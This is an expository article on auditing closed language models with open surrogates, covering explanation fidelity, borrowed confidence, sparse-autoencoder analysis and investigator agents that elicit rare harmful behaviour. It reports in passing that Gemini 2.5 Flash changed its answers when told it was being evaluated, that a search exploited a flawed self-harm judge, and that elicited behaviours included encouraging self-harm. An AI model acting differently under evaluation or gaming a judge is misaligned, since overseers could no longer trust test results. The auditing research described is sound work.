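### Testing a borrowed explanation

The weights predict an answer for any altered copy, so anyone can test them on a different model. If the weights from Qwen 7B predict that the sentence without "superb" is negative, the tester gives that copy to GPT-4o and checks whether it answers "negative". Fidelity here is the share of altered copies on which the prediction matches the target model's answer.

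Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on each other, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. These are the results for predicting Qwen 32B's answers to multiple-choice questions on high school computer science, one subject in a benchmark called MMLU:

| Model that produced the LIME explanations | All questions, % | Questions where the two models agree, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B itself | 88.9 | 88.9 |
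| Qwen 7B | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 61.5 | 78.5 |

Even a model's own explanations don't reach 100%, because adding up weights is too simple to capture everything the model does.

Explanations from very small models can be badly misleading. On film-review sentences, those from Qwen 0.5B predicted GPT-4o's label only 26.4% of the time, far worse than chance, while those from Qwen 7B did so 89.3% of the time. Qwen 0.5B's explanations predicted its own labels 98.8% of the time, probably because it gave nearly the same label whichever words were missing. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a similar limit in using small proxies to predict how a change of training data affects a larger model. The proxies usually tracked the larger model well, but the smallest ones could fail to.

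Liu and colleagues use two checks to catch bad proxies. For each new task, they compute explanations from both models on up to 50 inputs and test statistically whether the proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. Then, for each input they want to explain, they check that the two models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they pay for an explanation from the target.

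The "over 90%" figure is therefore relative to the target's own explanations, on inputs where the models agree. In the computer science example, the threshold would be about 80%. Qwen 7B scores above it and Qwen 0.5B just below, but the margins of error are 3 to 6 points, so neither result is certain.

The reported saving for GPT-4o is 88.2%, but on MMLU it averaged only about 71%, presumably because the models disagreed more often and the system had to fall back on GPT-4o. Screening can take 50,000 calls to the target model, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with far more than 50 answers to explain.

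### Shorter prompts and poisoned examples

Liu and colleagues also used the borrowed explanations to shorten prompts. Many prompts include solved examples before the real question, and each example adds to the cost. They removed the examples with the lowest weights first, as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, they could remove 70.1% of the examples using explanations from a small Qwen model, 75.5% using GPT-4o's own explanations, and 58.8% when removing examples at random.

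Across eight tasks, the borrowed explanations achieved 91.7% as much compression as GPT-4o's own. Random removal achieved about 75% as much, so the borrowed explanations closed about two thirds of the gap between random removal and GPT-4o's own explanations.

The other use was repairing a prompt. The researchers added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy on film-review sentences fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative weight in the explanation. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with explanations from the open model and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own. Removing examples at random raised it to 87.1%.

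In both cases the user can test how well GPT-4o does on the edited prompt, so a bad explanation does little damage. An auditor who wants to know why a closed model recommended rejecting a loan application has no such test for the explanation.

### From log-probabilities to attributions

Chlenski and colleagues set a harder test, which is whether deleting a sentence moves two models by similar amounts. They measured the movement in log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of two possible answers. The constant that depends on the whole vocabulary cancels out of this difference. For a true-or-false question, with z for the activations of the last layer and u for each token's fixed list of weights, that leaves

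log-odds = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

The direction v is the same for every prompt, so the log-odds are a linear readout of the last layer. If the activations change by Δz, the log-odds change by exactly Δz · v.

An attribution is the change in log-odds from deleting one part of the prompt. For example, deleting a sentence might lower the probability a model gives to "true" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the probability it gives to "false" from 0.1 to 0.4.

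- With the sentence, the log-odds are log(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08.
- Without it, they are log(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.22.
- The sentence's attribution is 2.08 − 0.22 = 1.86.

A positive attribution means that the sentence pushed the model towards "true", and a negative one that it pushed towards "false".

The attribution also splits into three factors:

attribution = length of Δz × length of v × cosine of the angle between them

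A deletion can therefore change the activations greatly without affecting the answer, if the change is at right angles to v. In the open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined, most of these cosines were close to zero and the highest were around 0.4, so most of what a deletion changes inside a model has little effect on whether it answers "true" or "false".

### Four kinds of fidelity

Surrogate fidelity is how well a measurement on the surrogate predicts a measurement on the target. Chlenski and colleagues define four versions:

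| Kind | What it compares | Access needed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds on the same prompts | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution | The two models' attributions for the same deletions | Log-probabilities |
| Mechanistic | Internal signals in both models, such as attention or the length of Δz | Activations |
| Cross-level | An internal signal in the surrogate with the target's attributions | Log-probabilities |

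On true-or-false questions, each is an r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can explain from the other's. It ranges from 0, where a straight line explains nothing, to 1, where one set of numbers determines the other exactly. Scale doesn't matter, so a surrogate whose log-odds are always half the target's still gets 1.

Nobody outside the developer can measure mechanistic fidelity for a closed model. Cross-level fidelity is the closest substitute, and researchers need it to claim that something found inside an open model explains a closed model's behaviour.

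### Eleven models compared

The study covered four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage. Chlenski and colleagues deleted each sentence of each prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question, which gave 27,516 deletions.

| BoolQ, median over pairs of models | r² |
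|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Attribution fidelity, deleting single words | 0.168 |
| Agreement on attention | 0.904 |
| Agreement on the length of Δz | 0.843 |
| Agreement on the angle between Δz and v | 0.201 |
| One model's attention as a predictor of another's attributions | 0.002 |

The figures are lower for the pairs most relevant here, which combine an open model run locally with a model accessed through an API. The median for these pairs was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for sentence attributions, and the attribution figures ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. Three of the six models accessed through an API were large Llama models, which are open, so these results aren't purely for closed models.

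The researchers tested how much of the 0.451 could arise without either model responding to a sentence's content. They shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The shuffled r² was 0.175, nearly all of it from the question, because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. With passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models do agree to some extent about the content.

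Random variation doesn't account for the remaining disagreement between models. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated that if noise were the only source of disagreement, every pair would have an r² of at least 0.913. Gemini gave identical results in all five runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from two months earlier, because the model behind the interface had changed.

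Attention measures how heavily a model draws on each part of the prompt when it produces its answer. Different models attend to much the same sentences, but they do not necessarily work in the same way. Attention has no sign, so two models can both attend to a sentence that pushes one towards "true" and the other towards "false". Attention does contain some information about the size of a sentence's effect, regardless of direction, with an r² of about 0.13 on passage sentences.

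The length of Δz does better, explaining 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on passage sentences. A surrogate's internals can therefore indicate fairly well how much a sentence matters to another model, but not the direction of its effect. Chlenski and colleagues call the overall pattern an "access–validity inversion", because the signals that need the most access are often less informative than deleting text and reading the output.

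They also gave all the models the same ten alternative system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) on 400 difficult problems about whether one statement follows from another. The average r² between two models' resulting shifts in log-odds was only 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was about 0.84 for log-odds under a given prompt but just 0.095 for the shifts. A system prompt optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Testing new instructions on an open model is therefore a poor way to predict their effect on a closed one.

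### When the correct answer is held fixed

The claim that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it is based on the gap between 0.718 and 0.451. That gap comes partly from how the calculation mixes "true" and "false" questions.

Suppose one model gives log-odds of 5, 6 and 7 on three questions whose answer is "true", and −5, −6 and −7 on three whose answer is "false". A second model gives 6, 7 and 6 on the first three and −6, −7 and −6 on the others. The r² between the models is 0.98 over all six questions but zero within each group of three, so the high overall value reflects only that both models answer correctly. Attributions largely avoid this effect because each is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, which cancels the part that depends only on the answer.

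Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on smaller groups of questions:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, either answer | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both models right, answer is "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer is "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

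The order is clearly reversed in the last two rows. When both models are right and the correct answer is held fixed, they agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. The paper's abstract mentions a reversal when both models answer correctly, but the fourth row shows that this condition isn't enough by itself.

The reversal should also be read with caution. Keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly removes all the log-odds on one side of zero, and a narrower range of values tends to lower r² even for similar models. The attribution figures are more stable and show moderate agreement, at roughly 0.43 to 0.59 however the questions are divided.

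Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 model pairs, those with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

### Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions can hide cases where the surrogate is reliable. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to recognise those cases using Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. They used "support", the largest amount by which any single sentence in the passage pushes the surrogate towards its own answer.

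In an invented example, the question is whether a bridge opened before 1930. The passage has three sentences, which cover the bridge's location, its opening in 1926 and its traffic. Qwen answers "true" with log-odds of 4.0. Deleting the sentence about the opening year lowers the log-odds to 0.5, so support is 3.5. Deleting either of the other sentences changes the log-odds by at most 0.2, so Qwen's answer depends almost entirely on the sentence about the opening year.

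In the third of questions with the highest support, the sentence with the most influence on Qwen also had the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other two thirds. For the high-support questions, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Much of this agreement can therefore be achieved without a model, but Qwen still improves on word overlap by a substantial 19 percentage points.

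The rule also worked for the five other models accessed through an API. The open model matched them on 76% to 86% of high-support questions and 43% to 53% of the rest. Pairs of those models matched each other on 78% of high-support questions and 49% of the rest. On these questions, a 14-billion-parameter open model predicted GPT-4o's answers about as well as another large model would have.

Qwen's confidence is a worse guide than support to whether its top sentence will match those of the other models. The match rate was 57% on the third of questions where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest. A model can be very sure of an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

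Support helps an auditor mainly with "true" answers, which a single sentence often states outright. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage never mentions, which deleting sentences can't reveal. For Qwen's "false" answers, the match on high-support questions was only 53% to 68%.

The other weakness is that a surrogate that gets the answer right is a poor source of explanations for the closed model's mistakes, which are what people most want explained. On high-support questions that the target model got wrong, its top sentence matched Qwen's 66% to 80% of the time when Qwen made the same mistake. When Qwen was right, the match rate fell to between 40% and 49%, no better than on low-support questions.

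### Why the two studies sound so different

The main reason is that the two studies score different things. Suppose deleting part of a prompt changes the closed model's probabilities of "true" and "false" from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.4. Its answer is still "true". Liu and colleagues score only the answer, so they would count an explanation borrowed from an open model as correct if it predicts "true" for the shortened prompt, even if the deletion barely affected the open model. Chlenski and colleagues would compare the attributions, which are 1.86 for the closed model (the drop in the log ratio of the two probabilities) and close to zero for the open one, and find that the models disagree.

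Counting answers also makes a high score easier to reach. If the target keeps its original answer on 75% of the altered copies, an explanation that always predicts that answer scores 75% without identifying any important words. Liu and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Their results for Qwen 0.5B suggest the baseline would be high, since restricting the test to questions where the models agreed raised Qwen 0.5B's score from 61.5% to 78.5%, within 4 points of Qwen 7B's.

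Restricting the questions also affects the comparison between the studies, because the 90% figure excludes inputs on which the models disagree and the 0.451 includes them. Attribution fidelity rises to 0.586 when both models are right, so the results are closer under similar conditions.

The two studies also differ in task and purpose. A word like "superb" pushes almost any competent model towards "positive", so explanations of film-review labels should transfer well. Liu and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to get explanations good enough for editing prompts, and they found one. Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know whether research on open models reveals how closed ones work. That would be a much stronger claim, and it needs closer agreement than they found.

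### Do models converge on the same representations?

One reason to expect surrogates to work is that capable models may come to represent the world in similar ways. A model's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that the input produces. Huh and colleagues proposed this idea in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in design, training data or type of input.

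Whether this is true depends on how one measures similarity. Global measures compare the overall arrangement of many inputs, while local measures check only whether the same inputs are close neighbours in both models. Two models might both place a question about tax refunds next to one about tax deductions, but differ in how far apart the two are and how both relate to questions about football.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a model's size can inflate similarity scores. After correcting for this, it compared language models with image and video models and found little evidence that their representations converge globally as the models grow, but strong evidence that they increasingly place the same inputs near each other. It calls this weaker version of the hypothesis the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

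*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the resemblance. It derives how similarly networks should represent artificial languages that share the upper rules of their grammar but differ in the lower ones. The predictions roughly agree with measurements on real language models. This paper, too, favours local measures of similarity.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights had similar representations but reasoned differently. By a measure called CKA, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design. However, CKA is one of the global measures that need correcting, so these two numbers are weak evidence about whether training makes models agree on neighbours.

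Even if two models agreed strongly on neighbours, which would mean that they sort inputs in similar ways, one model's explanations might not be valid for the other. An explanation depends on how the activations change when part of the input is removed, and on whether that change affects the answer. In the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined, attributions hardly agreed in the first half of the layers (r² of at most 0.08), and r² reached about 0.40 only at the last layer. They suggest that training makes models agree on likely outputs but allows them to differ elsewhere.

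### Circuits, long answers and current models

Researchers who study the internals of models often look for circuits, the components that work together on a task. A well-known example of such a task is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting sentences from a prompt doesn't identify these components, so neither study tested whether circuits found in open models also exist in closed ones.

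Evidence from open models is mixed on whether circuits found in one model transfer to another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites earlier findings that similar algorithms recur across model sizes and even architectures, although the specific components vary. It also notes that most of this work uses models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in models with different architectures and about 1 billion weights each. It speculates that, if this holds at larger sizes, circuits found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4.

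Even within one model, a circuit may not work across all versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on different versions of the same task, for instance with active or passive sentences. A circuit found on one version often failed on another. In 7 of 136 pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other version. Applying a circuit from an open model to a closed one therefore assumes that it still works when both the model and the wording change.

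Long answers are also largely untested. Chlenski and colleagues used only questions with a fixed set of answers, because log-odds require two or more known options. Liu and colleagues included 200 open-ended questions, but told the models to reply within 10 words and scored each reply by how close its meaning was to the original reply.

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes a method that could extend to longer text. A small model calculates how probable the large model's answer is with and without each part of the prompt. The small model's attributions correlated highly with the large model's. But the method relies on a small model from the same family, trained on the same data, and outsiders can rarely get one for a closed model.

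The closed models in both studies are now old, and all answered without reasoning first. A current model may write thousands of hidden tokens before it answers, and deleting a sentence could change that reasoning in ways that a surrogate's immediate "true" or "false" doesn't reflect. Nobody has measured attribution fidelity for GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini 4, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement unchanged without log-probabilities.

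An outsider who sees only the model's text could estimate log-odds by asking the same question many times. If 100 runs of the full prompt gave 80 answers of "true" and 10 of "false", and 100 runs with one sentence removed from the prompt gave 50 and 40, that sentence's estimated attribution would again be 1.86, with a margin of error of about 0.8. Explaining one answer to a ten-sentence prompt would take 1,100 runs, 100 with the full prompt and 100 with each sentence removed.

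The method also fails when the model is confident. At log-odds of 10, "false" would turn up about once in 22,000 runs, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a sentence had lowered the log-odds from 20 to 10 or done nothing. GPT-4.1's log-odds on some BoolQ questions were above 30.

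## Auditing a closed model's answers with an open model

Open models can help an auditor learn which of a closed model's answers to trust, what habits show up across thousands of answers, and which ordinary questions bring out bad ones. Most of this requires only the closed model's text, and auditors often don't need to know why the model gave an answer.

### Borrowing Llama 2's confidence

In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a person. This requires a confidence score that tends to be higher when the answer is right. In 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 returned log-probabilities that could be used as this score. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) therefore took the answer from the closed model and the confidence score from an open one, usually Llama 2 70B.

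GPT-4 and Llama 2 get the same multiple-choice question. GPT-4 picks an option and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Llama 2 also picks an option, and the probability it gives to its own pick becomes the score for GPT-4's answer.

If GPT-4 picks C while Llama 2 gives B a probability of 95%, the system still scores GPT-4's answer at 0.95. Using Llama 2's probability for C would avoid this, but it would also lower GPT-4's score whenever GPT-4 was right and Llama 2 was wrong, and GPT-4 was the more accurate model (73.5% against 58.8%). The score borrowed from Llama 2 is best understood as a measure of how easy the question is.

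Shrivastava and colleagues mainly report the area under the coverage–accuracy curve, which they call AUC and which differs from AUROC. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, starting with those where confidence is highest. Suppose four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accuracy is 100% if the system gives only the first answer, 100% for the first two, 67% for the first three and 75% for all four. The AUC is the average of these figures, about 85%. A random order would average 75%, the model's accuracy on all four questions. A perfect order would reach only 94%, because full coverage includes the wrong answer.

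The tests used 12 question sets, with up to 250 questions from each. Eight were MMLU subjects, such as abstract algebra and professional law, and the other four were TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and MedQA.

| Average over 12 datasets, % | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 58.1 | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| AUC with the model's own stated confidence | 59.0 | 73.5 | 80.5 |
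| AUC with Llama 2's confidence | 71.9 | 76.3 | 82.1 |
| AUC with both mixed | 72.2 | 77.2 | 83.4 |

Ordering GPT-4's answers at random would score 73.5%, and a perfect order would score about 96%. GPT-4's stated confidence achieves about 31% of that possible improvement, Llama 2's confidence 38%, and the mixture 44%.

### Why mixing the two helps

The mixed score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − α) × GPT-4's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's confidence

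The best α, the weight on Llama 2's confidence, was 0.4 for GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 states a confidence of 0.9 on two questions, and Llama 2's confidence is 0.95 on the first and 0.35 on the second. The mixed scores are 0.92 and 0.68, so a person checks the second question before the first.

Ties like this were very common because GPT-4 stated only eight different values across all 12 datasets, and half the time it stated 0.9. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. With α at 0.001, which in practice only breaks ties, the AUC was 83.0%, so most of the benefit of mixing came from ranking answers that GPT-4 had given the same value.

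Asking GPT-4 five times and combining the results also gives a finer score, and this method reached 82.8%. Adding Llama 2's confidence raised that to 84.6%, the best result in the study.

Using an open model's confidence helped less as the closed model got better. It added 12.9 points to GPT-3.5's AUC but only 1.6 to GPT-4's. Llama 2's confidence was hardly better than GPT-4's own at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 65.7% against 64.6%), though combining the two raised it to 69.9%. The gap between a small open model and the best closed ones may matter even more on hard questions. If the open model is unsure about nearly all of them, its confidence can't show which ones the closed model will get wrong.

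The result on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, is more worrying. Llama 2's confidence had an AUROC below 55%, close to guessing, while GPT-4's own stated confidence reached 66.5%. A plausible reason is that a model can be very confident in a misconception that appears thousands of times in its training data.

An operator can still use the method with a closed model that returns only text, by running a small model once per question. They would need a few hundred questions with known answers to choose the threshold. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear how well the method works for a paragraph of advice.

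### Turning activations into a list of concepts

A confidence score applies to a single answer. To find patterns across thousands of answers, an auditor can run them through an open model and record its activations.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number usually takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites them as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. For one token with activations x, it computes

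a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

The first line produces the long list, a, in which the function σ sets most entries to zero. The second uses a to compute x̂, an approximation of the original activations, x. Training adjusts the weights (W and b) to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty for using many entries at once. As a result, an entry often becomes active on text with a common theme, such as mentions of dogs. Nobody chooses the themes in advance. A language model labels each entry after training by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

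Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to analyse text written by other models. They had Llama 3.3 70B read each document and applied an SAE with 65,536 entries, trained by the company Goodfire, to its activations. For each entry, they kept the highest value it reached on any token in the document. This turned the document into a long list of concepts, each with a strength.

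This makes it possible to search for texts by trait as well as by topic. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search model returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that kept repeating the French for "of fear and".

Llama 3.3 70B is not small, since its weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. Jiang and colleagues also tried a smaller reader, with 8 billion weights, for searches.

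### Grok-4 and nine other models

To compare models, Jiang and colleagues gave them the same prompts and counted how often each SAE entry was active in the answers. If an entry for clarifying questions is active in 45% of one model's answers and 25% of the next-highest model's, the difference is 20 points. They relabelled the 200 entries with the largest differences, had a language model summarise these as at most ten hypotheses, and had another model check every answer against each hypothesis.

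On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 points more often than nine other frontier models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. In one example, a riddle described eggs in a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and went through several possible readings.

The same method showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered programming problems differently when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. Across 2,000 problems, its answers showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often, and gave formal definitions in an academic tone 18 percentage points more often, than without that prompt. An auditor could have found this with only Gemini's text.

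The usual alternative is to have a language model compare the answers directly. Jiang and colleagues found that this used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method and found smaller differences. It was also less reliable at finding odd combinations of traits. When they hid ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others, the SAE method found them, but the language model did so only when the texts were in certain orders.

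An SAE can only find concepts it has an entry for. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 entries had labels, perhaps because Goodfire had removed many features related to harm. Many auditors would be looking for harm, though removing those features may be a sensible precaution for a public tool. An entry can also stay inactive on text that fits its label because a more specific entry activates instead.

### The reader's activations and the writer's

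All of these activations come from Llama, and they would be the same if a person had typed the text. They show how Llama interprets the text but don't show what the closed model computed when writing it.

Suppose GPT-5 writes that a bridge is certainly safe. When Llama reads the sentence, its entry for expressions of certainty correctly becomes active. But GPT-5 might have given "safe" a probability of 55% and "unsafe" 45%. The sentence doesn't reveal those probabilities, so Llama's activations can't either. Similarly, an entry labelled "deception" may activate on a story about a liar but not on a fluent lie.

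The finding about Grok-4 is unaffected, because it concerns only how often certain kinds of text appear. A claim about what a model is trying to do needs other evidence, and access to the activations of the model that wrote the text would help. *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page on 3Blue1Brown's mathematics education site, summarizes one such method from Transluce, a non-profit that builds AI auditing tools. Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders translate a model's internal states into short lists of concepts and can reveal information the model fails to report, such as a secret hint it has received. Outsiders can't use them on a closed model because they don't have access to its internal states.

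Auditors can use the open model to form a hypothesis and then test it on the closed model. In the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Jiang and colleagues noticed that role-play prompts were increasingly associated with answers that treated objects as people. To check this, they generated 185 new role-play prompts. Each newer model treated objects as people more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. This evidence comes from GPT-5's answers to new prompts, so it would hold even if the SAE's labels were wrong.

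### Finding personal data at Rakuten

The distinction between reader and writer matters less when the question is only about the text. Whether a message contains a phone number, for example, doesn't depend on what the person typing it had in mind. The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in customers' messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the purpose was to keep this data from reaching model providers.

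Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system in which an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main model and processes each message sent to it, but not its answers. An SAE turns the activations from layer 12 into 32,768 entries per token, and a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, labels each token as one of four kinds of personal data or none. Goodfire trained the probe on invented messages to avoid using real customers' data.

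The probe had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the data. Goodfire takes this as a sign that a model's internals contain information that prompting doesn't bring out. That may be true, but the probe also learned from labelled examples, which the prompted model didn't have, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each advantage.

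DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, is a better comparison. On Rakuten's real messages, it found as many items as the SAE probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. An operator with only this task might as well fine-tune a small model. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argues that probes are easier to extend, because adding a second one takes almost no extra compute once Llama is running and leaves the first unchanged.

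The SAE also generalized better from invented to real messages than probes on raw activations did. This surprised Goodfire, since most earlier studies had found no such advantage. The advantage didn't appear in English-only tests. Cost is a clearer benefit, as the probe, which Rakuten put into use, was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy.

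### Training a model to ask the right question

An investigator is a model trained to write prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in a target model. Auditors can use one to look for behaviours that don't appear in the target's existing answers. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a study partly from Transluce, both the investigator and the main target were versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

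To start training the investigator, the researchers collected the target's answers to a large set of prompts, then taught the investigator to produce each prompt from its answer. They started with the prompts because it's easy to get an answer from a prompt but hard to guess the prompt from an answer.

In the next stage, the investigator writes several prompts for a desired answer y, and the system scores each prompt x by

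reward = log P_target(y | x)

Direct preference optimization, the method that Matryoshka Pilot used, then trains the investigator to write the higher-scoring prompts more often. Suppose the desired answer has a log-probability of −60 after one prompt and −45 after another. The target would practically never write that exact answer after either prompt, but the second makes it much more likely. The investigator can therefore improve long before any of its prompts produces the answer.

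Some investigators learned mostly to tell the target to repeat the answer, which is the easiest way to get a high score but shows only that the target can copy. Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written, which pushed them towards other strategies.

When a behaviour can take many forms, the auditor writes a rubric, which is a question about the answer. One model writes an answer that fits the rubric, and a second writes a prompt that would lead the target to give that answer. In the first stage, a separate verifier scores the answer by the probability it assigns to the rubric's desired verdict.

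Li and colleagues turned wrong answers from TruthfulQA into 3,600 rubrics. One was that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The investigator wrote an ordinary question about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama replied that the cape's movement and colour are designed to stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. (Bulls respond to the movement.)

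The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the rubrics when the best of 25 prompts was counted for each. The first-stage investigator, trained only to guess prompts from answers, reached 81.7%, so the later training added 3.5 points. On a second set of rubrics, based on descriptions of personality disorders in a psychiatric manual, the full method reached 80.7% and the first-stage investigator 75.5%.

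The paper's abstract calls the 85% a hallucination rate, but it is the share of cases in which at least one of 25 prompts got Llama to support a false claim, not the share of Llama's answers that were false. If the prompts succeeded independently, a success rate of just 7.4% per prompt would produce the same figure. The verifier was the same Llama model as the target. This matters less than it might, because the rubric already contained the false claim and the verifier only had to decide whether the answer supported it.

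### How often does the behaviour occur?

Some behaviours are so rare that sampling gives the investigator nothing to learn from. If the target behaves badly in one answer out of 10,000, eight answers to a prompt will almost always earn a reward of zero. Schwettmann explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that Transluce deals with this by sampling from a separate proposal model. This gives a smoother reward, which Transluce calls the propensity bound (PRBO). According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's page, it is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a criterion.

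The standard argument for such a bound is short. Suppose that a proposal model q writes only answers that show the behaviour. Then

log P_target(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [log P_target(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

where the average is over answers y that q writes. For example, q writes two such answers, each half the time, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.1% and 0.02%. The target must show the behaviour at least 0.12% of the time, the sum of the two, and the formula gives a slightly lower figure, about 0.09%. The investigator gets a useful number for every prompt, even if the target never shows the behaviour in testing.

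But the formula requires the target's probability for a text it didn't write, and only open weights reliably provide that. Transluce used it on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all open models. Li and colleagues' rubric experiments also used only an open target. Their paper includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in tests of attacks on safeguards.

*WeirdChat*, a later catalogue from Transluce (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), covers six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3.6. It contains more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour and over 175,000 annotated conversations. Some patterns are serious, such as encouraging self-harm in reply to an ordinary-looking prompt, while others are just strange, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. An operator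 who plans to use one of these six models as an advisor or monitor can look up the odd or harmful behaviour it might show.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the rate of each pattern by giving the target the same prompt many times. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. This method also works on closed models, but rare behaviours require many answers. A sample of 100 answers would have a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and 1,000 answers would give its rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

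One of their two search methods also needs only text, since it works by generating and testing a huge number of prompts. An auditor could run it directly on a closed model, or try prompts on the closed model that worked on an open one. The second option is cheaper but less certain to work, because models responded very differently to the system prompts that Chlenski and colleagues tried. A prompt that makes Qwen misbehave may have no effect on GPT-6 Astra.

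Any such rate also depends on the judge. An early version of the self-harm judge counted putting ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation, and the search exploited this flaw. People then reviewed the conversations and corrected the rubrics over several rounds. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six targets.

The rate also depends on the investigator, so a low rate may only mean that the investigator wasn't very good. Anthropic compared 16 frontier models with Bloom, a tool that generates test scenarios automatically, and reported the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for a behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) later added a stronger search to the same kind of test. It found more of the behaviour in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and it overturned the earlier safety ranking of the models. One small Qwen model's average score for encouraging self-harm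 rose from 51% to 100%.

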